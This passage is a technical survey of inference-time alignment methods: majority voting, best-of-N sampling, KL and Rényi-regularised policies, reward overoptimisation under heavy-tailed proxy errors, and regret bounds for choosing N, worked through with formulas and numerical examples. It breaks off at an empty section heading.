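Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the limit the modal ceiling and measure it. They used a public set of 256 attempts at each MATH-500 problem by Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that answers correctly about 27 per cent of the time. At least one attempt was correct on 88 per cent of the problems, but majority voting levelled off at 45 per cent after about 64 samples. The model was correct in more than half its attempts on only 20 per cent of the problems. On the other problems that voting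 got right, the correct answer won with a minority of the votes because the wrong attempts were split among different answers.

Bay and Yearick advise developers to stop sampling once the number of votes is on the order of 1/Σ_a p(a)², a measure of how many answers are in serious contention. This works across a benchmark if close contests are rare, but it can be badly wrong for a single problem, because the number of samples needed depends on the top answer's lead, which this measure does not capture. In the three-answer example, the measure is 2.9, but voting needs about 810 samples to become reliable.

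In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) also studies how scattered errors are, mainly by measuring the probability that two independent wrong answers to the same problem coincide. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, using the same weights. Althoubi ran two of them, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, in both modes on five benchmarks. Including other models, the study collected 74,944 samples.

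Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On MATH-500 it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the number of distinct answers over the whole benchmark fell from 522 to 339. The comparison could be misleading, because the reasoning mode makes fewer mistakes and so makes them on different problems. Althoubi repeated it using only problems that each mode had got wrong at least twice. The probability rose in nine of the ten cases, and the tenth had too few such problems to compare.

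This should weaken voting, but Althoubi did not find a clear loss. Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were correct, from 37 per cent to 14 per cent. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. When correct attempts were in the minority, voting recovered the correct answer 10 per cent of the time for reasoning models and 14 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study used only eight samples per problem, so it provides little evidence about the limit of large N.

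Althoubi weighted the votes by signs of the model's own confidence, such as its token probabilities or the length of its response. Weighted voting was not significantly better than plain voting in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and the two agreed 98.5 per cent of the time. These weights came from the same model as the answers, so the result does not contradict the gains from a separate reward model.

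### Which limits apply to best-of-N

The modal ceiling does not apply to reward-based best-of-N because it does not count how often an answer appears. The table shows what each method does as N approaches infinity, assuming π_ref can produce the correct answer and the conditions of the relevant theorem hold.

| Method | Result for a given problem |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Correct if the correct answer is the most common under π_ref |
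| Vote weighted by exp(r/β) | Correct if it is the most common under the tilted policy |
| Best-of-N, perfect verifier | Always correct |
| Best-of-N, imperfect reward | Correct with a probability set by the top of the reward range |
| Majority of the Bests | Correct if it is the most common answer from best-of-N |

Bay and Yearick place real reward models between two extremes, a perfect verifier and a score that reflects only how common an answer is. Some do worse than this range allows. In the MATH-500 results above, best-of-128 with ArmoRM and Llama was 9 percentage points less accurate than voting. If wrong answers receive the highest scores, best-of-N fails even on problems where the most common answer is correct.

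Concentrated errors also affect the methods differently. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.30 and its responses are 1.5 times as likely as any others to score extremely highly. Best-of-N's success rate then tends to 0.39 as N grows, however the remaining 0.70 is divided among wrong answers. If seven wrong answers share it equally, majority voting and Majority of the Bests both succeed. If two share it equally, each has probability 0.35, so majority voting fails. Majority of the Bests still succeeds, because best-of-N selects each wrong answer only 30 per cent of the time. If all the errors fall on a single answer, both forms of voting fail, while best-of-N is still right 39 per cent of the time.

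## How gains in the proxy reward carry over to the true reward

A small KL divergence rules out both large losses and large gains in the true reward, as long as extreme values of the true reward are rare enough. Whether the true reward rises at all depends on the proxy's errors, especially those in its highest scores.

### The square-root bound

For any policy π and any β, the penalised objective is at most β log Z, the value that the tilted policy achieves. Rearranging gives a limit on the expected reward:

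E_π[r] ≤ β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β log Z

The next step is to limit Z. Let μ be the mean reward under π_ref. The reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every number t,

E_ref[exp(t(r − μ))] ≤ exp(σ²t²/2)

Roughly, extreme rewards are then no more common than under a normal distribution. A normal reward satisfies the condition with equality, and σ is its standard deviation. Setting t = 1/β shows that β log Z is at most μ + σ²/(2β), so

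E_π[r] − μ ≤ β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every β. The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2 KL), which gives

E_π[r] − μ ≤ √(2σ² KL(π ‖ π_ref))

Mroueh proves this bound and applies it to best-of-N by replacing the KL divergence with its upper limit, log N − (N − 1)/N. At N = 1,000 the bound allows a gain of 3.44σ. Best-of-N comes close to this when rewards are normal, because the highest of 1,000 normal scores is on average 3.24σ above the mean. The tilted policy reaches the bound exactly for normal rewards, so no training method can do better at the same KL divergence unless the rewards have a heavier upper tail. In the earlier table of reward distributions, for example, tilting gains 1.59 at 0.636 nats when the reward has an exponential upper tail and a standard deviation of 1, while the bound for normal rewards is 1.13.

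The bound also applies to the true reward, with the true reward's own σ, but it does not guarantee any improvement. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 responses and returns the one that comes first alphabetically. This policy's KL divergence from the reference is also about 5.9 nats, but its average quality is unchanged if quality is independent of alphabetical order.

If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, and the average can rise or fall by at most √(KL/2). A policy 0.02 nats from the reference can therefore change a pass rate by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing. Best-of-N has a tighter limit, because Mroueh also bounds its total variation distance from π_ref by

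N^(−1/(N−1)) − N^(−N/(N−1))

This is 0.25 at N = 2 and 0.47 at N = 4, compared with 0.31 and 0.56 from the KL divergence.

A positive guarantee requires some knowledge of the error, meaning the proxy reward minus the true reward. The gain in true reward equals the gain in proxy reward minus the rise in average error. If the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_e, the square-root bound limits that rise, so

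true gain ≥ proxy gain − σ_e √(2 KL)

For example, if the proxy is normal with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-100 raises it by 2.51, and √(2 KL) is at most 2.69. With σ_e = 0.5, the true reward must rise by at least 1.16. With σ_e = 1, the lower bound is −0.18, so the true reward might not rise at all. These bounds are pessimistic because they hold however the error depends on the true reward.

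### Independent errors

Suppose instead that the error is independent of the true reward. If both are normal with mean zero and variances σ_e² and σ_t², the average true reward among responses with proxy score s is

s × σ_t²/(σ_t² + σ_e²)

The true gain is therefore the same share of the proxy gain for every N. With equal variances the share is one half, so at N = 1,000 the proxy reward rises by 4.58 standard deviations of the true reward, and the true reward rises by 2.29. Increasing N always raises the true reward. Tilting gives the same share.

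The result changes when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every t > 0. A very high proxy score is then more likely to come from an enormous error than from a good response with a moderate error.

In a crude example, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy matches it for 999 responses in 1,000 and overstates it by a random amount between 100 and 10,000 for the other one. If the candidates include any of these faulty responses, best-of-N selects one of them, and its true quality is close to random. The average gain in true reward is 1.52 at N = 10, 2.27 at N = 100, 1.19 at N = 1,000 and practically zero at N = 10,000. Best-of-N rarely selects a faulty response until N approaches 1,000, as the Np bound on rare events implies.

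### Catastrophic Goodhart

A KL constraint can fail more severely than a limit on N. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π_ref, some policy has an expected proxy reward as high as desired and a KL divergence from π_ref as small as desired. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy's average true reward stays close to that of π_ref or falls below it.

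For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1. Suppose also that a policy returns an ordinary sample 99.9 per cent of the time and otherwise draws from the responses that score above 10,000. Those responses average 20,000, so the policy raises the average proxy reward by about 20 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.0105 nats. If it instead draws from the responses that score above one million, with probability 1 in 100,000, the gain is still about 20 points but the divergence drops to 0.00015 nats.

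This works because the KL divergence in nats is roughly the frequency times the log of the probability ratio, and under a heavy tail that log grows more slowly than the reward. With an exponential tail, the same method requires about one nat per point of reward, and with a normal tail the number of nats per point rises with the threshold.

The square-root bound limits the change in a sub-Gaussian true reward under such a policy to 0.14σ at 0.0105 nats, however much the proxy has risen.

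For a proxy like this, no tilted policy exists. The theorem shows that bad policies with excellent objective values exist, but it does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that the proxy reward and the KL divergence may well both grow, possibly along with true quality. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget. A policy can make its rare exploits more extreme while adding little KL divergence, and they expect this to raise the proxy reward more than improving ordinary responses would.

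Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward of the penalised optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero. This result relies on the independence assumption, which they think real reward models violate.

A model with a limited response length has finitely many outputs, so its rewards cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, but they can still follow a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters. To check for heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and found that the scores were approximately normal. Scores on random token strings were harder to classify.

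They then searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that returned it one per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by 0.019. The paper prints 0.026, which does not match its inputs. For this reward model, the exploit required far too much KL divergence to matter. But the test measured the tail of the proxy, so it gives only indirect evidence about the tail of the error.

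### Bounds for heavier tails

Best-of-N never multiplies a probability by more than N, so it cannot reproduce the policies in the example above, the first of which multiplies the probability of high scores by 100,000. But a KL limit gives little protection once a developer mixes best-of-N with ordinary sampling. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains an example that shows this when restated for best-of-N.

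Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability exp(−√t), a heavy tail, and a policy runs best-of-N with probability 1/log N and otherwise returns a single sample from π_ref. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's divergence from π_ref is at most 1/log N times that of best-of-N, so it is always less than one nat. Yet the average reward is about 10 at N = 1,000 and 17 at N = 1,000,000, compared with 2 under π_ref, and it keeps growing with log N.

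Zhang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α, where α is greater than 1:

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = [1/(α − 1)] log E_π[(π/π_ref)^(α−1)]

Rényi divergence of order 2 gives more weight to large probability ratios than KL divergence does. It is about 4.6 nats for both of the policies that gained 20 points, although their KL divergences are 0.0105 and 0.00015. A Rényi constraint also changes the form of the best policy. At order 2, the best policy multiplies π_ref by the amount by which the reward exceeds a threshold, and gives zero probability to responses below it. Above the threshold, the weight grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, as it does under a KL constraint.

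Their guarantee covers rewards for which the chance of exceeding t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), up to a constant factor. Tails are normal-like when θ = 2, exponential when θ = 1 and heavy when θ is smaller. For large D_α, the gain in reward is at most of order D_α^(1/θ). For best-of-N, D_α is at most log N, so the gain grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart behaviour. This is correct in that the proxy reward cannot grow without limit at a fixed N, but the theorem bounds only the proxy. With independent errors and θ below 1, the true reward under best-of-N can still return to its starting level as N grows. The theorem also does not cover power-law tails, such as the 1/t² tail in the earlier example.

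### The top of the ranking

For best-of-N, the whole question reduces to a single curve. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses whose proxy rank is u. In the continuous case, the winning rank has density N u^(N−1), so the average true reward of best-of-N is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

Khalaf and colleagues had already used this representation. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use it to work out when more samples can do harm. Adding one more draw changes the average true reward by

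V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

The factor u^N (1 − u) is the probability that the first N draws all rank below u and the new one ranks above it. In that case, the extra draw adds the rise or fall in Q at u to the true reward. If Q never falls, more samples never reduce the true reward. If Q rises and then falls, V(N) does the same or moves in only one direction. In general, V(N) never has more turning points than Q.

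At N = 64, almost half of the selected responses come from the top one per cent by proxy reward. A proxy error confined to that one per cent can therefore have a large effect on the results while barely changing the proxy's average accuracy. For the same reason, a test with a few dozen samples per prompt provides very little information about how best-of-10,000 would perform.

The shape of Q near the top depends on the errors. Suppose 30 per cent of responses are correct, and each response's score is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, plus an independent error. By Bayes' rule, a score of s multiplies the odds that the response is correct by the ratio of the error's density at s − 1 to its density at s. The table gives the resulting probability that a response is correct. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, and Student's t has power-law tails.

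| Score | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Laplace error, scale 1 | Student's t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.538 | 0.432 |
| 3 | 0.839 | 0.538 | 0.557 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.538 | 0.392 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.309 |

Suppose a correct response has a true reward of 1, an incorrect one has a true reward of 0, and the proxy score is the true reward plus an error. A score of 10 then requires an error of 9 if the response is correct and 10 if it is incorrect. With normal errors, 9 is far more likely than 10, so the score is almost conclusive evidence that the response is correct. With Laplace errors, 9 is e times as likely as 10, and 99 is e times as likely as 100, so a score of 100 is no stronger evidence than a score of 10. With Student's t errors, 99 and 100 are almost equally likely, so an extreme score is weak evidence of whether the response is correct.

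Gui, Shao and colleagues prove the same pattern for any bounded true reward with independent errors. With normal errors, the true reward under best-of-N rises towards its maximum as N grows. With Laplace errors, as with the exponential noise considered earlier, it levels off at the average true reward of a policy tilted by the true reward. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to its average under π_ref, so the best N is finite if any N beats that average.

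They tested these predictions on simulated data with N up to 512, in 162 cells that each combined an error type, a correlation between proxy and true reward, and either a shape for the true-reward distribution or a type of noise. The main set of 54 cells used a uniform true reward, as the theory requires, and 24 of them showed a statistically supported decline. These were exactly the cells with Student's t errors of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom. Normal and Laplace errors never produced a decline. A higher correlation moved the decline to a larger N and made it smaller, but did not prevent it.

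The theory predicts that the gain over π_ref eventually shrinks like N^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. This should also happen at ν = 30, but the simulation showed only improvement there. At N = 512, N^(−1/ν) is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30, so seeing the decline at ν = 30 would take a far larger N.

### Errors that depend on quality

Normal errors are safe in these results only because they are independent of the true reward. If scores vary more among incorrect responses than among correct ones, the top-ranked responses can be mostly incorrect, even though incorrect responses score lower on average.

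Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this as a contest between two maxima. If a model is correct with probability p, then N draws contain about Np correct responses and N(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives each maximum a typical height and a typical spread for large N. The theorem compares the gap between the two heights with the larger of the two spreads:

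- If the gap grows without limit in favour of correct responses, accuracy tends to 1.
- If it grows without limit in favour of incorrect responses, accuracy tends to 0.
- If the ratio of gap to spread settles at a finite value, accuracy tends to a constant.

If scores are normally distributed, the highest of N scores is typically about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. When N is large enough, the top score therefore typically comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, whatever the means, or from the group with the higher mean if the standard deviations are equal.

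With two draws, selection affects accuracy only if one response is correct and the other is not. If a single draw is correct with probability p, and a correct response outscores an incorrect one with probability a, best-of-2 changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2a − 1), so it helps whenever a is above one half. A reward model can meet this condition and still give its highest scores mostly to incorrect responses, in which case accuracy rises at first and then falls as N grows.

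Yano and colleagues estimate where the two maxima draw level. With means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and incorrect responses, this happens at about

N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Suppose correct scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and incorrect scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25. The formula then gives N ≈ 3,000. For p = 0.3, a direct calculation shows that accuracy peaks at about 0.55 near N = 40, drops to 0.43 at N = 3,000 and is back to 0.30 around N = 50,000. The formula's value therefore falls late in the decline, and Yano and colleagues warn that it is not the exact optimum. It is also very sensitive to the standard deviations. Lowering σ_w from 1.25 to 1.1 raises it to 5 × 10²¹, and accuracy then keeps rising until N is in the millions.

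Even when the scores of correct responses have the heavier tail, the probability of error falls slowly as N grows if the reward model is imperfect. If the scores of correct and incorrect responses are normally distributed, this probability shrinks like a power of N, and more slowly still if the two distributions have equal standard deviations. With a perfect verifier, it shrinks exponentially in N.

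Gui, Shao and colleagues find the same effect when the size of a normally distributed error varies continuously with the true reward. As N grows, best-of-N converges to the level of true reward where the errors are largest. If the errors are largest at the lowest level, best-of-N ends up worse than random selection. They added 12 cells to the original 162 to test this. In six of them, the errors were largest at low true reward, and four of those showed a supported decline. In one failing cell, the proxy still ranked 82.8 per cent of response pairs correctly.

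### Evidence from real reward models

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had a larger variance. If scores are normally distributed, this combination makes accuracy eventually fall as N grows. Accuracy did fall in some settings, but in others it levelled off or kept rising. Normal and similar distributions fitted the scores reasonably well, but a good overall fit is weak evidence about the extreme tail, which determines the outcome.

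Failures were rarer in the public data that Gui, Shao and colleagues used, which had 32 responses per prompt. They examined 13 reward models on five tasks, or 65 combinations. In six of these, the top eighth of responses was less accurate than the average response. All six involved MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, selection lowered accuracy from the start, and best-of-32 was about 17 points less accurate than a single sample.

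In these data, overall ranking accuracy was also a good predictor of which combinations would benefit from a smaller N. It scored 0.972 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A direct measurement of the top eighth scored 0.983, a difference that could be due to chance. A failure at a ranking accuracy of 0.828 is possible, but the real data give no sign that it is common.

In a separate test, Gui, Shao and colleagues took 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem and varied only the reward model's input. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model was given both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no clear decline as N grew. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen six points by N = 256. When they masked the question but kept the usual conversation format, the decline was small and not statistically supported, so the missing question may not fully explain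 the six-point drop.

### Fitted curves and the amount of preference data

The first systematic measurements of this decline came from Gao and colleagues, who fitted a separate formula to each method. With d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref), the gains in true reward were

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each method, and β is not the KL penalty. For best-of-N, the gain at first rises in proportion to √KL, which has the same form as the square-root bound. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If it peaks at 2 nats (N of about 19), it returns to zero at 8 nats (N of about 8,100).

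Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-N both to raise the true reward and to lower it. At the same proxy reward, the two methods had similar true rewards.

Neither formula can hold for all d. The reinforcement learning formula has infinite slope at d = 0, which contradicts the square-root bound if the true reward is sub-Gaussian. The best-of-N formula falls without limit as d grows, which is impossible if the true reward is bounded. Both formulas summarise measurements over a limited range of d and do not explain why the true reward declines.

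Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. In their model, true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a random fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and a KL budget of K nats. The gain in true reward is then at most

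σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit in K is the square-root bound. The limit in M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so a policy cannot do better than the best of about 2pM normal rewards. Aouad and colleagues also construct a proxy that comes within a constant factor of this limit.

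The limit therefore rises slowly with more data. If one response in 100 is relevant, increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit from 2.87σ to 4.17σ. Increasing the KL budget beyond log(1 + 2pM) cannot raise the limit further.

The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average true reward that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192. They then repeated the measurement with tilting, which they approximated by reweighting the same 8,192 responses per prompt.

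With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation for best-of-N and 99.1 per cent for tilting. With the largest proxy, it explained 97.2 and 97.0 per cent. The growth is clearly much slower than √M, which explained only 80 per cent for best-of-N with the smallest proxy. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. Log M explained 99.0 per cent in the same case, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the researchers added noise to the smallest proxy's training data. With noiseless comparisons, √(log M) fit the results for the two larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin.

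The theory explains why the true reward stops rising but not why it falls. The proxy is the average true reward of a response given the comparison data, so its expected value under any policy equals the expected true reward. A larger KL budget cannot lower the highest achievable proxy reward, so it cannot lower the true reward. More samples cannot make best-of-N worse with this proxy, because Q never falls. In this model, overoptimisation requires a proxy that scores some responses higher than the comparison data justify.

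## Regret bounds and the choice of N

Two papers reach opposite conclusions about whether best-of-N is optimal when the reward is imperfect. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, adapt the framework from their work on sharpening and prove that best-of-N can be suboptimal even with a well-chosen N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that it is optimal with a well-chosen N. Both papers fix a single prompt and bound the regret, the shortfall in true quality against a comparison policy π*. The results differ because the papers use different measures of reward error, quality and how far π* is from the base policy.

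### Squared error and coverage

Huang and colleagues measure quality by the expected true reward r*, and assume that r* and the proxy r̂ both lie between 0 and R_max. Their measure of reward error is the mean squared error on ordinary samples:

ε² = E_ref[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²]

The coverage of a policy π is the average factor by which it multiplies reference probabilities, taken over its own responses:

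C(π) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

A policy's coverage equals one plus its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. For example, if a policy samples only from a set of responses with total reference probability 1/16, and keeps their relative probabilities unchanged, its coverage is 16. In the formulas below, C without an argument is the coverage of π*.

Coverage limits how much the reward error can grow when the policy changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error under π is at most ε√C(π). With ε = 0.01 and coverage C(π) = 16, the bound is 0.04.

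No method can do much better than this. Suppose the responses fall into 16 equally likely groups and the proxy gives them all the same score, but one group has a true reward 4ε higher than the rest. The proxy's mean squared error is (1/16)(4ε)² = ε², and a policy that returns only the better group has coverage 16. A developer who sees only the proxy cannot tell the groups apart. Whatever method they use, it will return the better group at most one time in 16 for at least one choice of that group, and its regret will then be at least 3.75ε. Huang and colleagues prove a general lower bound of ¼ε√C for coverages of 16 or more.

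### The two-part bound for best-of-N

Let J be a policy's average true reward and Ĵ its average proxy reward. The regret of best-of-N splits into three differences:

J(π*) − J(π_N) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π_N)] + [Ĵ(π_N) − J(π_N)]

The proxy's error under π* is at most ε√C. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of any response by at most N, so its coverage is at most N and the proxy's error under π_N is at most ε√N.

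The remaining bracket, the middle one, is the amount by which best-of-N falls short of π* on the proxy. We can bound it by comparing best-of-N with a sampler that approximates π* by rejection sampling from the same N candidates, accepting y with probability min{1, π*(y)/(M π_ref(y))}. Best-of-N does at least as well on the proxy because it takes the highest-scoring candidate. The rejection sampler loses reward in two ways. It returns responses with a probability ratio above M too rarely, but by Markov's inequality these have total probability at most C/M under π*. It also accepts nothing with probability roughly exp(−N/M). Setting M = N/log(R_max/ε) makes this second loss about ε, which is small enough to ignore.

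Adding the pieces gives the theorem, up to constants, for N at least of the order of C log(R_max/ε):

regret ≤ R_max C log(R_max/ε)/N + ε√N

The first term of the regret bound falls with N, because more candidates make it easier to find responses as good as those of π*. The second rises, because best-of-N increasingly selects responses that the proxy scores too highly. The best N is of the order of [R_max C log(R_max/ε)/ε]^(2/3), and the regret bound is then of the order of [R_max C ε² log(R_max/ε)]^(1/3).

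If we ignore constants and set C = 16, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, the bound is smallest at N ≈ 600, where it is 0.37, or about nine times ε√C. When N is above 1/ε² = 10,000, the second term alone exceeds the largest possible reward.

Best-of-N can actually incur a loss that grows with N, as the rising term in the bound suggests. Suppose one response in N has a true reward ε√N below all the others but a proxy reward just above theirs. The proxy's mean squared error is then about ε². Best-of-N returns one of these faulty responses at least 63 per cent of the time, so it loses at least 0.63ε√N compared with a policy that avoids them and has coverage close to 1.

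Huang and colleagues also prove that for every N there is a problem with bounded coverage on which the regret of best-of-N is at least of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms. The exponent comes from balancing two losses. Suppose π* returns a response from some excellent set with probability q, and the reference policy does so with probability q², so that the coverage of π* is about 2. Best-of-N needs about 1/q draws to return these responses as often as π* does, and with far fewer draws it loses about q. With 1/q draws, errors in the proxy can add ε/√q to the regret. The two losses are equal when q = ε^(2/3).

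The problem in this theorem may depend on N, so no formula that sets N from ε and C alone can always achieve regret of order ε√C. Tuning N on labelled data for the problem at hand may still give good results.

The regret bound for Best-of-N improves if π* never multiplies any probability by more than a constant C_∞. The imitation can then use M = C_∞ without any truncation error, so the falling term becomes R_max exp(−N/C_∞). With C_∞ = 16 and the other numbers as before, N = 74 gives a bound of about 0.1 instead of 0.37. Huang and colleagues expect C_∞ to be much larger than C in general.

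### Chi-squared regularisation

Their alternative is to charge for coverage directly:

maximise E_π[r̂(y)] − (β/2)[C(π) − 1]

Here β is the price of chi-squared divergence, not KL divergence. The solution has the form that Zhang and colleagues found for a Rényi constraint of order 2:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max{0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β}

with the threshold λ chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. If proxy rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and β = 0.02, then λ = 0.8. The policy drops the bottom four fifths of responses and gives the others a weight that rises linearly from 0 to 10.

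This penalty grows in step with the damage that reward errors can do. Since π scores at least as well as π* on the penalised objective, its average proxy reward is lower by at most (β/2)[C − C(π)]. Reward errors add at most ε√C + ε√C(π), and ε√C(π) is at most (β/2)C(π) + ε²/(2β). The terms in C(π) cancel, leaving

regret ≤ ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β)

At β = ε/√C, the right-hand side equals 2ε√C. In the example, this is 0.08, which is within a small factor of the regret no method can avoid.

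InferenceTimePessimism, the sampler that Huang and colleagues build on this policy, needs no training. It draws N responses and finds the λ at which their weights average 1. It then draws a second batch, accepts each response with probability proportional to its weight and returns the first one accepted. If it accepts none, it returns one more ordinary sample. It needs N on the order of R_max/β times a logarithm, or about 4,200 in the example, ignoring constants. A requirement of this kind is unavoidable, since any method that uses fewer than about 1/ε draws can have a regret of order 1/N.

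For a fixed β, the guarantee holds at every sufficiently large N, so increasing N further cannot push the regret above the bound. The regret can still rise with N if it starts below the bound.

Huang and colleagues compare the two methods on several tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with the OASST reward model, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased for several language models. InferenceTimePessimism stayed close to its best accuracy, and its average proxy score stopped rising at a level set by β. Huang and colleagues also report several cases in which its best result beat best-of-N's. Sriraman and Block, however, say that in the same experiments optimally tuned best-of-N mostly did better, either in quality or in the number of samples required.

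### Pairwise error and win rate

Sriraman and Block object that squared error changes when a developer rescales the proxy, although best-of-N does not. They also point out that people usually train reward models on comparisons between responses, so a true numerical reward may not exist. They therefore measure quality by the true win rate against π_ref, and reward error by the pairwise error:

η = E[|φ_r̂(y, y′) − φ_r*(y, y′)|]

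Here y and y′ are independent draws from π_ref, and φ_r(y, y′) is 1 if y has the higher reward, ½ if the rewards are equal, and 0 otherwise. Without ties, η is the fraction of pairs that the proxy puts in the wrong order.

Either error can be small while the other is large. If the proxy is the square of a non-negative true reward, η is zero but ε can be large. If all true rewards lie within 0.01 of each other and the proxy reverses their order, ε is at most 0.01 but η is 1.

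In place of coverage, the paper uses the part of π* that lies beyond a probability ratio of M:

E_M = E_ref[max{0, π*(y)/π_ref(y) − M}]

This is zero if π* never multiplies a probability by more than M. The same three-way split of the regret then gives, up to constants,

regret ≤ (M + N)η + E_M + exp(−N/M)

The term Nη arises because best-of-N can make a misjudged response at most N times as likely. Setting M = N/log(1/η) makes the exponential term equal to η, so the bound is at most on the order of Nη log(1/η) + E_M.

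The lower bound has almost the same form. For any method, there are rewards and a comparison policy for which the regret is at least of the order of the smallest value of Mη + E_M over all M. Best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of this when N is well chosen. Under squared error, other methods can replace the ε√N term in the regret with ε√C, where C is far smaller than the N that best-of-N needs. Under pairwise error, no method can avoid the linear term Mη. A separate result shows that, even with a perfect reward, competing with a policy that has ratios up to M can require about M samples, up to logarithmic factors.

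### A worked case

Suppose π* has probability ratios of at most 10 and the pairwise error is 0.02. Then E_10 is zero, and with M = 10 the constants in the argument above are all 1:

regret ≤ 0.2 + 0.02N + exp(−N/10)

The bound is smallest at N = 16, where it is 0.72. A policy with ratios up to 10 can have a win rate of at most 0.95, which it reaches by returning only the top tenth of responses. If best-of-N had a regret of 0.72 relative to that policy, its win rate would be 0.23. Ordinary sampling already has a win rate of 0.5, so the bound is useless here.

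A direct calculation gives a tighter bound. If no two proxy rewards are equal, the win rate of best-of-N under the proxy is N/(N + 1), and its true win rate is lower by at most Nη. With η = 0.02, the true win rate is therefore at least N/(N + 1) − 0.02N. This lower bound is highest at N = 6, where it is 0.737, so the regret is at most 0.213.

No method can guarantee a regret below 0.09. Suppose the responses fall into 50 groups, each with probability 0.02, and one unknown group is better than the rest, but the proxy gives every response the same score. Then η is just under 0.02. Any method must return at least one of the groups no more than 2 per cent of the time. If that group is the better one, π* can return it 20 per cent of the time. Each percentage point of this gap of at least 18 points lowers the win rate by half a point, so the regret is at least 0.09.

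The table also includes a specific faulty proxy that orders responses correctly except that it puts the worst 1.01 per cent at the top. Its pairwise error is 0.02 too.

| N | Win rate under the proxy | Guaranteed true win rate | True win rate with the faulty proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.627 | 0.657 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.737 | 0.808 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.720 | 0.823 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.621 | 0.801 |
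| 50 | 0.980 | none | 0.592 |
| 100 | 0.990 | none | 0.362 |

At N = 100 the proxy win rate is almost perfect, but the selected response loses to an ordinary sample nearly two times in three. The guarantee also depends on an accurate proxy, and does not rise above 0.5 for any N if η is greater than 1/12.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

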